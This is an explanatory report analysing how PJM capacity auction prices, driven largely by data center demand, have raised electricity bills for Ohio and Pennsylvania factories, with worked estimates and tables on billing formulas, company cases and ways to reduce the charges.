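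Capacity makes up about 10% of residential bills and up to three times that share of manufacturers' bills, according to a July 2026 Reuters story republished by Inside Retail as *How are data centers driving up manufacturers power costs*. The share is larger for manufacturers because a factory's other charges are much smaller per unit of energy. A home pays for substations, poles, local wires, meters and customer service, all spread over a small amount of energy. A large factory often takes power at high voltage, uses little of the local network and spreads its fixed costs over far more energy.

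The table shows how this works, in cents per kilowatt-hour. The capacity figures come from the formula, and the others are round numbers for illustration.

| Part of the bill | Home | Factory, 100% load factor | Factory, 50% load factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Capacity | 2.5 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Transmission | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Distribution and riders | 11.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Total | 20.5 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
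| Capacity's share of the bill | 12% | 16% | 23% |

Capacity makes up a larger share of the steady factory's bill than of the home's because the factory's distribution charge is small. If the factory paid as much as the home for distribution and riders, capacity would make up only about 7% of its bill.

Distribution alone does not explain a 30% share, however. For capacity to be 30% of a steady factory's bill, the factory's total electricity cost would have to be about 4.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is less than the table's figure for energy alone. A factory with a load factor of 50% would reach 30% at a total of 8.4 cents, which is more plausible. The top of the Reuters range therefore probably describes factories that use power unevenly and draw heavily on summer afternoons, or that buy energy at unusually low prices.

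AEP Energy's *What you need to know about PJM Capacity Price Increase* similarly says that capacity may account for up to a third of a customer's electricity costs. Joseph Bowring, who heads the market monitor, told the think tank Brookings (2026) that energy makes up about half of the wholesale power bill but can range from 40% to 80%. Capacity and transmission account for the rest. A factory that pays little for distribution has a bill close to the wholesale bill, so a capacity share of a quarter or more is unsurprising.

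PJM's own forecast implies a similar range. When it announced the $329.17 price, PJM expected customers' bills to rise by 1.5% to 5%, according to S&P Global (2025). The charge per megawatt of peak demand rose by about 19% that year, which would add 1.5% to a bill if capacity makes up 8% of it, and 5% if capacity makes up 26%. This check is rough because the range also reflects differences in how states and suppliers pass on costs.

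PJM's formula gives a megawatt of factory demand the same weight as a megawatt of household demand. Reuters also writes that manufacturers often pay an outsized share of capacity costs, which is true in the sense that capacity makes up a larger part of their bills than of a household's. A home with a peak load share of 2.5 kW pays about $247 a year more for capacity in 2026/27 than in 2024/25, within the $220 to $320 that News From The States gives as the added cost for an average Pennsylvania household. With the other costs in the table held constant, the same price increase adds about 12% to the home's bill, 16% to the steady factory's and 26% to that of the factory with a 50% load factor.

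## What did the affected factories report, and how did they respond?

In Reuters' *Big Tech data centers are driving up power bills at America's Rust Belt factories* (7 July 2026), three manufacturers describe their power costs or their plans to cope with them. Reuters based the article on US Energy Department price data and interviews with nearly a dozen manufacturers and industry advocates.

The monthly capacity charge at the Belden Brick Company in Sugarcreek, Ohio, rose from $1,600 to $12,000. According to Reuters, the company's electricity costs had been fairly stable for years, then rose 90% in 2025, mainly because of that charge. Plaskolite, which makes plastic products, paid $1.2 million a year for capacity across its Pennsylvania and Ohio facilities, up from $200,000 the year before. Tosoh SMD of Grove City, Ohio, which makes materials used in electronics, may move more production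 to nighttime, Reuters reports, though it gives no cost figures for the company.

All three companies belong to the same trade group, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Reuters Shows the Real Cost of Getting Forecasts Wrong* (2026). Brad Belden, the brick company's president, chairs the association's energy committee and sits on its board, according to its *Manufacturers Plan with Discipline, Utilities Should Too* (2026). He had already argued in the *Akron Beacon Journal* that February that utilities profit from inflated demand forecasts. Companies with large increases have the most reason to talk to a reporter, while a factory still on an old fixed-price contract would have had little to tell. So the three accounts are a poor guide to what a typical factory pays, even if the bills are accurate.

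### Do the reported charges fit PJM's formula?

Belden's charge rose 7.5-fold, while the auction price rose 9.3-fold between 2024/25 and 2025/26. PJM's billing formula explains nearly all of the gap.

| Calculation for an Ohio factory with constant peak demand | Rise from 2024/25 to 2025/26 |
|---|---|
| Base auction price alone | 9.3-fold |
| With the final 2024/25 price of $29.50 | 9.1-fold |
| With the lower forecast pool requirement as well | 7.9-fold |
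| With the higher reserve target PJM later listed for 2024/25 | 7.7-fold |
| Belden's reported charge | 7.5-fold |

The $29.50 figure comes from PJM's *2024/2025 RPM Third Incremental Auction Results* (2024). It applied in most of Ohio, but not around Cincinnati. Rounding could explain the small remaining difference. If Belden had really paid $1,560 a month at first, its charge would have risen 7.7-fold.

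Both of Belden's figures imply a peak load share of about 1.6 MW, so the company may not have changed how it used power. The $12,000 charge appears to date from before June 2026, because the 2026/27 price would bring it to about $14,300 at the same peak load share.

Plaskolite's charge rose only sixfold, which may reflect where its plants are. The final 2024/25 price was $50.22 in the PPL, Met-Ed and Penelec zones, which cover much of central and eastern Pennsylvania. A factory there would have seen its charge rise about 4.5-fold, so the overall rise for a company with plants both there and in Ohio could easily be sixfold. But western Pennsylvania mostly paid $29.50, and Reuters does not give the plants' locations. Rounding could also explain the lower figure, since a rise from $156,000 to $1.2 million would be 7.7-fold. At 2025/26 prices, $1.2 million pays for a peak load share of about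 13 MW.

The close fit suggests that both companies were paying for capacity roughly at cost. That would put them among the factories most exposed to the auction price.

### Can capacity explain a 90% rise in Belden's costs?

An extra $10,400 a month accounts for more than half of a 90% increase only if Belden's whole electricity bill was previously below about $23,100 a month. If the 90% compares all of 2025 with all of 2024, the earlier bill would have to be below about $13,500 a month, because the new charge applied for only seven months of 2025.

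Those are small bills for a factory with a peak load share of 1.6 MW. If such a factory had a load factor of 50% and paid 8.4 cents per kilowatt-hour for everything except capacity, its bill before June 2025 would have been about $50,000 a month. The extra $10,400 would have raised it by 21%.

Reuters does not state which plants or meters each figure covers. The $12,000 may be the charge on one meter and the 90% the increase for the whole company, or the other way round. Belden's energy rate may also have jumped if a supply contract ended that year. The average wholesale cost of power in PJM, including energy, transmission and capacity, rose 48.9% in 2025, from $55.52 to $82.67 per megawatt-hour, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). The reported capacity charge is credible, but it probably doesn't explain most of the 90% increase unless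 the bill was unusually small.

### What steelmakers reported

The Reuters article gives no plant-level figures for steel, aluminum, glass or paper, which are among the industries that use the most power. Two weeks before it appeared, Kris Westbrooks, president of the Canton, Ohio, steelmaker Metallus, told the Congressional Steel Caucus that the company's electricity generation costs had risen by about 70% since 2024, adding nearly $15 million a year. Westbrooks called this path "not sustainable" (*Testimony of Kris Westbrooks*, 2026).

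That sum probably includes higher energy prices. For capacity alone to add $15 million, Metallus would need a peak load share of 150 to 190 MW, depending on whether the comparison uses the 2026/27 or the 2025/26 price. That load is possible but high. A mill that melts scrap in an electric arc furnace typically needs 40 to 200 MW, according to SteelOrbis' *US steel industry stresses need for affordable, reliable electricity* (2026).

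MarketBeat's *Cleveland-Cliffs Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) attributes a loss of about $80 million in first-quarter operating earnings at Cleveland-Cliffs, another steelmaker, to a spike in winter energy prices and to higher electricity and gas costs. Capacity prices did not change that winter, so a higher energy bill does not always mean a higher capacity bill.

### Cutting use in the five peak hours

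A factory can lower its capacity charge by using less power in the five peak hours. The new peak load share takes effect the following June, so a cut made in summer 2026 lowers the charge for 2027/28. Each megawatt cut saves about $112,700 at that year's price, after applying PJM's forecast pool requirement of 0.926.

Each peak hour counts for a fifth of the total, so a factory that uses one megawatt-hour less in one of them saves about $22,500 in capacity charges. The electricity itself might cost $50.

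Nobody knows which five hours will count until the summer is over, so a factory has to watch the weather and PJM's demand forecasts and cut back on more days than it turns out to need. In 2025, a factory that cut back only in the early evening would have missed the mid-afternoon peak on 25 June and lost a fifth of the saving.

A factory that stopped 1 MW of machinery for four hours on 15 hot afternoons would save $112,700 if those hours included all five peaks. It would give up 60 megawatt-hours of use, so the saving is about $1,900 per megawatt-hour. That makes it worthwhile to stop a clay grinder or an air compressor that can catch up overnight, but not if the stoppage loses the factory an order or spoils a batch.

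Timing also limited how much factories could do after the first large bills. The Toledo Regional Chamber of Commerce's *Watt's-Up* (2025) warned businesses in May that higher charges would start in June. On 11 July, the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Power Bills Increasing This Summer* (2025) told members about a recorded presentation on managing their bills. By then, three of that summer's five peaks had passed. A factory that started cutting back only then could reduce its peak load share for 2026/27 by two-fifths as much as if it had cut back all summer.

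#### Why furnaces and kilns have little room to shift

Some equipment can't stop for an afternoon. A glass furnace has to stay hot for years at a time, because cooling would harden the glass inside and can crack the furnace lining. In an aluminum smelter, the molten metal starts to freeze if the power is off for more than a few hours. A sudden stop can also ruin the bricks moving through a tunnel kiln.

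Many glass furnaces and brick kilns burn gas, but their fans, pumps and controls still need electricity around the clock. A brick plant may be able to grind clay outside peak hours if it can store the ground clay, but the equipment that has to keep running limits how far the plant can reduce its capacity charge.

Electric arc furnaces are more flexible because they melt steel in batches, and a mill can delay the next batch. AIST's *As Electricity Demand Increases, Steel Mills Hold a Big Bargaining Chip* (2026) reports that finance chiefs from the steelmakers Nucor and CMC made this point at an industry conference in May. They argued that utilities are unlikely to favor data centers over steel mills, because the mills' willingness to pause production at peak times makes them valuable to the grid. A mill that cut its demand by 100 MW in all five peak hours would save about $11.3 million a year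 at the 2027/28 capacity price.

#### Who pays when one factory cuts back

Most of that money comes from other customers, because PJM bases a zone's capacity obligation on its own forecast. PJM's *Questions on 5CPs and Peak Shaving* explains that cutting use in the five peak hours usually lowers a customer's share but is not an effective way to lower the zone's forecast. The forecasting model it describes uses daily peaks from 18 summers, so cuts in a few hours barely change the result.

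The zone that contains FirstEnergy's Ohio utilities has a capacity obligation equal to about 12,400 MW of peak demand in 2026/27. If a steel mill there cut its peak load share by 100 MW, everyone else's charge would rise by about 0.8%, or about $115 a month for a factory with a 1.6 MW share. If every customer cut back by the same percentage, their shares would stay the same and nobody would save anything at first.

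Cuts that continue over many summers should eventually lower the forecast and the amount of capacity PJM buys. The price would take longer to fall, because supply is so far below PJM's requirement that demand would have to drop a long way before the price went below the cap.

### Moving work to the night

Tosoh is considering running more production on the graveyard shift, when electricity is cheaper, although Reuters notes that the shift is hard to staff. Moving work out of the afternoon would lower Tosoh's peak load share, and with it the capacity charge. If Tosoh instead added night work and kept the day shift as it is, the charge would stay the same but cover more output, so the cost per unit would fall.

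Extra pay for night shifts can offset much of the saving on capacity charges. Paying 25 workers an extra $2 an hour to work nights costs about $100,000 a year, nearly as much as a factory saves on capacity by moving 1 MW of demand to the night. Cheaper energy at night adds to the saving, especially for a factory whose contract follows hourly prices.

A factory may not need a night shift to get most of the capacity saving. In summer 2025, a plant that drew 1 MW from 7 a.m. to 3 p.m. and nothing afterward would have run through only one of the five peak hours, so its peak load share would have been about 0.2 MW. An earlier day shift in summer would be easier to staff than permanent night work, though a hot afternoon like that of 25 June would still add to the plant's peak load share.

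### Getting paid to cut demand

Factories can also earn the capacity price by promising demand response. Smaller customers usually take part through a company that combines many of them and keeps part of the payment.

PJM credits promised cuts in power use at less than the full amount offered, as it does with power plant capacity. The table shows an estimate of what 1 MW of promised cuts earns at the base auction price, before any fee, based on the amounts offered and accredited in PJM's July 2026 auction report.

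| Delivery year | Cuts offered (MW) | Accredited capacity per MW offered | Annual payment per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 9,321 | 1.09 | $11,500 |
| 2025/26 | 8,010 | 0.76 | $74,800 |
| 2026/27 | 8,020 | 0.69 | $82,900 |
| 2027/28 | 7,938 | 0.92 | $111,900 |
| 2028/29 | 7,714 | 0.91 | $107,900 |

The payment has risen more than ninefold since 2024/25, yet customers are offering less. Offers have fallen by 4% since the 2026/27 auction, which is the fairest baseline because it was the first held after customers had seen the high price. High prices have evidently not brought many new factories into the program. Some may find the interruptions too costly, and others may prefer to avoid the peaks on their own.

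In the July 2026 base auction, PJM accepted every offer of demand response in the zones that cover Ohio and Pennsylvania, so a lack of room did not keep factories out. The AEP zone accounted for 1,220 MW, the largest amount in the region. But a factory that sold its first commitment in that auction will not be paid until June 2028.

Factories that wanted to earn money from demand response sooner could bid into the last auction for 2026/27, held in February and March 2026, but it paid only half the base auction price. PJM accepted only 180 MW of the 579 MW that customers offered.

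A factory can't use the same reduction to earn a demand response payment and lower its capacity charge. If it cuts back because PJM called on it, the utility adds the reduction back to its metered use, and its peak load share does not fall. A factory that has already lowered its use at peak times also has less left to sell. At 2027/28 prices, the two approaches are worth almost the same per megawatt. To avoid the peaks, a factory has to guess the right hours. Demand response pays even if PJM never calls, but the factory must cut back when it does.

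Reuters reported that PJM had asked some users to reduce demand in the week before the article appeared, during a heat wave that pushed electricity use to a record. Those hot days were also likely to be among the summer's five peaks, so users outside the program who cut back then could save money too, starting in June 2027.

### Generating power on site

Timothy Ling, Plaskolite's senior environmental director, told Reuters that electricity "has become the highest-drama form of energy." Plaskolite is considering powering its operations with a direct supply of natural gas instead of the grid, and Belden is considering installing its own generation.

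An onsite generator lowers the capacity charge because PJM subtracts the output of generation behind a customer's meter when it calculates the customer's peak load, according to PJM's *Capacity Obligations for Forecasted Large Load Adjustments* (2024). Generating 1 MW in all five peak hours saves the same $112,700 a year as using 1 MW less, without interrupting production. This suits a continuous furnace or kiln better than the other ways to lower the charge. If the generator breaks down during one of those hours, the factory loses a fifth of the saving.

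Capacity savings alone rarely justify a new generator. At $3,000 per kilowatt, the high end of current estimates for a large gas plant, 1 MW costs $3 million, which capacity savings would take about 27 years to repay. If the generator runs all year, produces power for $10 per megawatt-hour less than the grid's energy price, and saves the factory a cent per kilowatt-hour in transmission charges, those savings and the capacity savings together would repay the cost in a little over ten years.

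That estimate depends on decisions the factory doesn't control. FERC may take the transmission saving away from some large users, and without it the payback is about 15 years. A lower capacity price would also lengthen the payback. A factory that leaves the grid entirely escapes the capacity charge, but it has to provide its own backup and is more exposed to gas prices, a risk illustrated by Cleveland-Cliffs' winter costs.

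Ohio has made onsite generation easier. According to *PUCO Chair French Senate Energy Testimony*, House Bill 15 allowed more types of generator to supply businesses directly and relaxed the requirement that they be on or next to the customer's site. In 2025, the state's siting board approved or received applications for more than 2,000 MW of onsite generation that can run on demand. That total covers energy-intensive users in general, so it can't be used to count the factories leaving the grid.

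### Raising prices and trimming other costs

Belden has raised its brick prices by 4%, but its profits have still shrunk. Higher capacity charges can't fully explain the decline if the $12,000 charge covers the entire company. The increase comes to about $125,000 a year. If customers kept buying as many bricks, a 4% price rise would recover that on sales of only $3.1 million, and a manufacturer of Belden's size presumably sells more. Either the company pays capacity charges on other meters, or other costs and weaker demand have also cut into its profits.

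Even so, a factory can't pass on its power costs indefinitely, because competitors outside PJM's territory don't pay its capacity price and can keep their prices down. Belden told Reuters that local manufacturers could soon be unable to raise prices or cut costs any further, and that some companies would be "on the razor's edge".

Some smaller companies are checking their bills for mistakes. Angela Collura Ames, who runs the utility bill auditing firm SM Engineering, told student journalists at the City University of New York that more small and mid-size companies were asking for help. An audit can uncover a wrong rate class or a peak load share based on faulty data, but it can't change the auction price.

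### Slower growth, relocation and closures

Reuters reports that manufacturers are also considering slower growth and, in some cases, relocation, but its article names no company that has decided to move and documents no closures. Paul Cicio, president of the trade group Industrial Energy Consumers of America, warned in the article that higher power costs can affect whether plants can keep operating.

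The capacity charge alone is a weak reason to move an existing factory. Plaskolite would pay about $1.4 million in 2026/27 if its peak load share stayed the same. Moving would save it at most that much a year, and probably less, because customers in other regions also pay for reserve supply in some form. The company would also have to set up new plants and replace or relocate its workers. The charge matters more to a factory that was already close to losing money, or to a company choosing where to put its next production line.

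Metallus is still investing in Ohio despite its complaint about power costs. Westbrooks told the caucus that the company spent about $110 million on new assets in 2025 and planned to spend about $70 million more in 2026. The US Army is helping to fund equipment in Canton to support artillery shell production. At the conference that AIST covered, Westbrooks said the company has also had trouble finding welders and electricians for its projects because data center developers offer better pay and hours.

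The North Star steel mill in Delta, Ohio, also kept running at full capacity. Recycling Today reported that the mill set a daily production record in the second half of 2025. Its shipments rose 3% to 2.98 million metric tons in the year to June 2026, according to SteelOrbis' *BlueScope's net profit surges in FY 2025-26 amid stronger US steel spreads*. Both mills benefited from steel tariffs, and North Star also earned a wider margin between the price of steel and the cost of its raw materials. Higher power costs did not stop production at these mills in a strong steel market, but their experience is little guide to how a brickmaker or a plastics company without that protection fared.

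It is also early to look for closures. The higher charges had been in force for 13 months when Reuters published its article, and factories with fixed-price contracts may not have paid them yet. A company with plants in several regions can also respond by sending new orders or its next investment outside PJM, without closing a plant.

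## How much have industrial electricity prices risen, and how much of that is capacity?

Average industrial electricity prices rose 31% in Pennsylvania and 26% in Ohio in the year to December 2025, compared with 7% nationwide. Household prices rose 14% in Pennsylvania and 9% in Ohio. Reuters calculated these figures from US Energy Department data in an article that Inside Retail republished. Capacity probably accounts for between two-fifths and half of the industrial increase in both states, and higher energy prices for most of the rest. In 2026 energy prices rose much further, so capacity's share of the total increase shrank even though the capacity price rose again.

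### What the industrial price measures

The underlying data come from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the department's statistical agency. EIA calculates an average price by dividing suppliers' revenue from a group of customers by the electricity sold to that group, rather than by collecting the rates customers pay (*Electricity Monthly Update*, 2026). According to EIA, this price includes generation, transmission, distribution, taxes and fees, with no separate figure for capacity.

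The average industrial electricity price mostly reflects what large users pay, because it weights each customer by consumption. It can rise even if no rates change, for example if a smelter with a cheap contract cuts production. It also combines factories that pay the current capacity price with others still on old fixed-price contracts.

Data centers probably don't distort Ohio's industrial figure much, because they fall mostly under commercial sales. The American Petroleum Institute's *The commercial sector is now the largest electricity consumer in Ohio* attributes the growth in commercial sales to them.

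Reuters compared two single months, which is risky because power prices swung widely that winter. Monitoring Analytics (2026) put the wholesale cost of power in PJM at $92.97 per megawatt-hour in January 2025 and $193.49 in January 2026, when Winter Storm Fern hit the region. By March it had fallen to about $85. A comparison made in January would have shown a far larger increase than one made in March.

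December came before the storm, though, and other months show a similar rise. The average price for all Pennsylvania customers rose from 12.99 cents per kilowatt-hour in May 2025 to 14.06 cents in June, when the new capacity price took effect, according to YCharts' *Pennsylvania Electric Utility Retail Price* (2026). It stayed at or above that level through November, long after the air-conditioning season, when it was 20% higher than a year earlier. In February 2026, prices for all customers were up 21.9% in Ohio and 19.5% in Pennsylvania from a year earlier, compared with 9% nationally, as Facilities Dive (2026) reported from EIA data.

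### Prices by state

Knakmuhs (2026), in *2025 Electricity Price Map*, reproduces EIA's averages for 2025. Texas and Wisconsin are outside PJM.

| State | In PJM | Industrial price (cents per kWh) | Household price (cents per kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Yes | 8.52 | 16.96 |
| Pennsylvania | Mostly | 9.36 | 19.30 |
| West Virginia | Mostly | 8.11 | 15.41 |
| Illinois | Partly | 10.14 | 17.69 |
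| Indiana | Partly | 8.89 | 16.23 |
| Texas | No | 6.55 | 15.47 |
| Wisconsin | No | 8.92 | 18.16 |

Ohio's factories paid less than Wisconsin's in 2025, but the Ohio average includes five months at the old capacity price. In the first three months of 2026, Ohio's industrial price averaged 10.53 cents per kilowatt-hour, 18% above the national average of 8.94 cents, according to *Ohio Electricity Rates*, which republishes EIA data. Ohio households paid almost exactly the national residential average in those months. The January storm probably raised the industrial average, which may therefore be higher than what Ohio factories paid later in the year.

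The national industrial electricity price reached 9.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in August 2026, up 7.3% from August 2025, while household prices rose 3.4%. The gap between the two increases is much wider in Ohio and Pennsylvania.

### How many cents came from capacity

Comparing the price increases with the capacity charge requires converting the percentages to cents. Ohio's 26% increase equals 1.8 cents if the December price was 8.52 cents, the 2025 average, or 2.2 cents if it was 10.53 cents, the price in early 2026. The December price was probably between the two. Pennsylvania's increase was 2.2 cents based on its 2025 average, or slightly more if December was more expensive than the year as a whole.

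The capacity price set at auction rose in June 2025 from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt-day, equivalent to 1.0 cent per kilowatt-hour for a factory that runs around the clock. PJM's billing formula reduces that to about 0.93 cents. At that rate, capacity would account for 43% to 53% of the increase in industrial electricity prices in Ohio and about 42% in Pennsylvania. In the central and eastern Pennsylvania zones where the earlier capacity price was $50.22, the rise was about 0.83 cents, or 37% of the state's average increase.

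Few factories run at a constant load. At a load factor of 75%, the capacity step was about 1.2 cents, more than half the increase in either state. However, factories that still had a fixed-price contract in December 2025 may have paid none of the increase. EIA's average includes factories with and without these contracts, and its price data don't show how large each group is.

The US industrial price rose 7%, or about 0.6 cents, so prices rose by 1.2 to 1.6 cents more in Ohio than in the country as a whole, and by about 1.6 cents more in Pennsylvania. A 0.93-cent rise in capacity charges would explain more than half of that gap. Capacity may account for less than that, because wholesale energy prices also reach factories faster in states where customers choose their supplier than in states where regulators set the whole rate.

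### What else raised the wholesale cost

The market monitor breaks down the wholesale cost of power into its parts, averaged over all the electricity that PJM's customers use. The table's 2024 figures come from Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), and the later figures come from its *Market Monitor Report* (2026), with months weighted by power use.

| Dollars per megawatt-hour | 2024 | August–December 2025 | January–July 2026 |
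|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 32.6 | 45.3 | 75.5 |
| Capacity | 3.6 | 20.3 | 19.3 |
| Transmission | 17.7 | 18.9 | 19.4 |
| Other | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Total | 55.5 | 86.3 | 116.5 |
| Capacity's part of the rise since 2024 | – | 54% | 26% |

In late 2025, capacity had raised the wholesale cost more than energy had. Those months best match Reuters' comparison, though the seasons differ from those in the 2024 average. A factory with a steady load pays less for capacity per kilowatt-hour than the average customer. Its costs would have risen by about 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, with 0.9 cents (40%) from capacity, 1.3 cents from energy and 0.1 cents from transmission.

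The total is close to the actual rise in Pennsylvania and slightly above the one in Ohio. This suggests that higher distribution charges and riders added little, but they could have added more if factories on fixed-price contracts had not yet paid the full wholesale increase. The monitor's figures cover only wholesale costs, so they don't show how much riders added.

Capacity's share of the increase is smaller when whole calendar years are compared. Of the $27.15 increase in the wholesale cost between 2024 and 2025, energy accounts for $16.69 (61%), capacity for $9.48 (35%) and transmission for $0.80 (3%). The higher capacity price applied for only seven months of 2025, so these shares understate its effect on a December bill.

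Capacity accounted for only about a quarter of the increase in wholesale power costs between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. It added about $14 per megawatt-hour to a total that rose by almost $59, from $77.78 to $136.53. *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* (Marshall, 2026) reports that capacity costs rose 398% over that period, compared with about 5% for transmission, but capacity started at less than $4 per megawatt-hour, which makes its percentage growth look large. Most of the rest of the increase came from energy, which averaged $155 per megawatt-hour in January 2026. Between 2024 and the first seven months of 2026, capacity accounted for 26% of the rise, or about 35% if January is left out.

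Capacity also seems cheaper in months of heavy use. It cost $15.90 per megawatt-hour in January 2026 and $22.46 in April, although the auction price was the same in both months. Customers owe a fixed amount each day, and in winter they spread it over more energy. This is another reason to be careful with single-month figures.

Transmission matters more to the size of a factory's bill than to its recent increase. Transmission cost more than capacity from 2019 until June 2025, when capacity overtook it and stayed ahead for the rest of the year, according to Monitoring Analytics. Over the first seven months of 2026 the two were almost equal, each about a sixth of the wholesale cost.

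The 22% rise in the capacity price in June 2026 added only about 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour for a steady load. Year-over-year comparisons after that date will therefore show capacity adding much less to the increase in electricity prices, even though factories are paying more for it than before.

### Why energy prices rose

Fuel was the main reason PJM's average energy price rose by $16.99 in 2025, to $50.73 per megawatt-hour. Monitoring Analytics attributes $9.94 of the increase (58.5%) to the cost of fuel and other materials that plants consume. If the same share applied to the steady factory above, those costs would account for roughly 0.7 of the 1.3 cents that energy added.

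Congested power lines then became the larger factor. In the first half of 2026, the average energy price was $20.79 higher than a year earlier. Fuel accounts for $7.26 of the increase, and a pricing rule for overloaded lines accounts for $9.43. When a line reaches its limit and no power plant can relieve it, PJM's operators may let the flow exceed the limit. PJM's software then applies a penalty price, normally $2,000 per megawatt-hour, which raises the energy price in places that depend on the line.

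Monitoring Analytics argues much of this increase was avoidable. PJM often triggers the penalty by entering a line limit about 5% below the real one, and the monitor considers the penalty wrong in about 94% of those cases. Overloads on 500-kilovolt lines became almost five times as frequent in the first half of 2026, mainly during the January storm, and PJM had used reduced limits in 95% of them. If the monitor is right, some of what factories paid for energy reflects PJM's operating practices rather than the cost of producing power. These are regional averages, and congestion raises prices in some zones and can lower them in others, so the effect on a factory in Ohio could be quite different.

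### Why industrial prices rose by a larger percentage than household prices

Most of the difference arises because factories started from a lower price. The table converts Reuters' percentages into cents, using the 2025 average to approximate the December price.

| Customers | Starting price (cents per kWh) | Rise in cents | Rise in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio industrial | 6.8 | 1.8 | 26% |
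| Ohio household | 15.6 | 1.4 | 9% |
| Pennsylvania industrial | 7.1 | 2.2 | 31% |
| Pennsylvania household | 16.9 | 2.4 | 14% |

In Pennsylvania, household prices rose slightly more than factory prices in cents, but less than half as much in percent. In Ohio, an increase of 1.8 cents would have raised the household price by 11%, close to the actual 9%. Households start from a higher price largely because of local network charges, which the capacity auction doesn't affect.

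Timing explains some of the rest. The capacity charge under PJM's formula rose by about 1.8 cents per kilowatt-hour in June 2025 for a home with a peak load share of 2.5 kW that uses 900 kilowatt-hours in 30 days. The average household price in Ohio rose by only 1.4 cents from all causes. This suggests that some of the capacity cost had not reached Ohio homes by December, as one would expect when utilities blend the results of several supply auctions. A factory whose contract passes capacity through at cost had been paying the full amount since June.

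Households may therefore catch up as older supply contracts expire. The Pennsylvania Independent Fiscal Office's *Pennsylvania Electricity Update* (2026) finds that the average "price to compare", the rate households compare with competing suppliers' offers, was 15% higher in 2026 than in 2025. The office attributes the recent increases largely to wholesale energy costs. It also notes that spending on local networks has raised household prices, so the part of the bill that capacity charges don't affect is growing too.

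### What the increases mean for margins, output and jobs

The effect of a price rise on a factory's profit depends on the share of revenue it spends on electricity. Suppose a manufacturer keeps 5% of its revenue as operating profit and can't raise its own prices or use less power. If it spends 2% of its revenue on power, a 26% increase in its power price costs it about 0.5% of revenue, or a tenth of its profit. If it spends 15%, the same increase costs it 3.9% of revenue, or more than three-quarters of its profit. The capacity part of the increase alone would take 4% to 5% of profit in the first case and about a third in the second.

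The increases in Ohio and Pennsylvania were more than 20%, large enough to matter to ordinary factories as well as heavy users of electricity. Economists and industry officials told Reuters that even a 1% or 2% increase in power costs can strain factory owners, because margins are often thin, but that is plausible only for heavy users. A 2% increase would cost the first manufacturer 0.04% of sales and the second 0.3%.

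Electricity sales are a poor guide to whether factories have cut production. US industrial customers bought 1.5% less power in August 2026 than a year earlier, while total sales rose 4.6%, according to EIA. But this is one month of national data, and industrial purchases also fall when factories become more efficient or generate their own power. In Ohio, commercial customers began buying more power than industrial customers in December 2024, six months before the first large increase in capacity charges, so the increase can't have caused that shift.

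Comparing factories in Ohio and Wisconsin before and after June 2025 could better show the effect on output and jobs, but the two states have different industries, and steel tariffs changed the market for some of them. A cleaner test would compare similar Ohio factories whose fixed-price power contracts, signed years earlier, ended at different times. If one contract ended in May 2025 and another a year later, the first factory would have faced the new capacity price a year sooner for reasons unrelated to its business. If factories like the first one cut jobs or output more during that year, higher power costs would be a likely cause. The test would need contract records that suppliers rarely publish, and it would measure the combined effect of energy and capacity costs, because both usually reset when a contract ends.

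## How much of the capacity cost is due to data centers?

Data centers account for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the $63.6 billion total from PJM's last four base auctions, according to the market monitor. For 2026/27, which factories began paying for in June 2026, the share is 45%. The monitor compares the actual totals with what the auctions would have cost without existing or planned data centers. Data centers probably explain a larger share of the increase since 2024/25 than of the total cost, between half and three-quarters depending on how one treats the price floor. Plant closures and PJM's rules also contributed, mostly to the first jump in price.

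### How the market monitor makes its estimate

The monitor has the sellers' offers, so it can rerun an auction under different assumptions. It takes data center load out of PJM's demand forecast, which lowers the reliability requirement and shifts the demand curve. It then clears the auction with the same offers and subtracts the new total cost from the actual one. The megawatt figures and the 2028/29 result below come from Monitoring Analytics' July 2026 slides, and the earlier results come from its annual report for 2025.

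| Delivery year | Data center load in forecast (MW) | Of which new (MW) | Actual total | Total without data centers | Difference | Share of actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 7,927 | 4,654 | $14.7 billion | $5.4 billion | $9.3 billion | 64% |
| 2026/27 | 11,993 | 7,892 | $16.1 billion | $8.9 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | 17,071 | 13,018 | $16.4 billion | $9.9 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
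| 2028/29 | 21,470 | 16,436 | $16.4 billion | $10.1 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |
| All four | – | – | $63.6 billion | $34.2 billion | $29.4 billion | 46% |

"New" load is the part that goes beyond the data centers already reflected in PJM's records of past demand.

Monitoring Analytics writes that data centers increased the 2026/27 auction's total by 82.1%, or $7.27 billion, from the $8.85 billion it would have cost without them. People also quote the effect as 45%, because $7.27 billion is 45% of the $16.12 billion the auction did cost. The 45% is more useful to a factory because it is how much lower the factory's charge would have been without data centers. A factory with a peak load share of 1 MW pays about $110,200 for 2026/27 and would have paid about $61,000.

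Reports about the price cap contain the same confusion. Utility Dive wrote in January 2026 that the 2027/28 auction would have cost $9.9 billion, or 38%, more without the cap. But $9.9 billion is 38% of the total without the cap, so the increase over the actual total would have been 60%.

Data centers added $10.48 in capacity costs per megawatt-hour, averaged over all the power that PJM's customers used in the first seven months of 2026, or 9% of the wholesale cost, according to Utility Dive (2026). That is more than half of the capacity cost in those months, but only about a sixth of the rise in wholesale costs since 2024, because energy prices rose so much. The estimate leaves out energy and transmission costs, which Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, told Utility Dive data centers have also raised.

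### How the price cap and floor distort the result

The data center load in the forecast almost tripled between the 2025/26 and 2028/29 auctions, yet the cost the monitor attributes to it fell by a third because of the temporary price limits. The monitor compares the auction price with the price in a simulation without data centers. More data centers can't raise the auction price once it reaches the cap, and the floor keeps the simulated price from falling very far, so the two prices stay fairly close together.

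The simulated totals imply that without data centers, the average price would have been about $110 per megawatt-day in 2025/26, when there was no price floor. For the next three years, the implied average is $180 to $205, not far above the floor of about $175 to $180.

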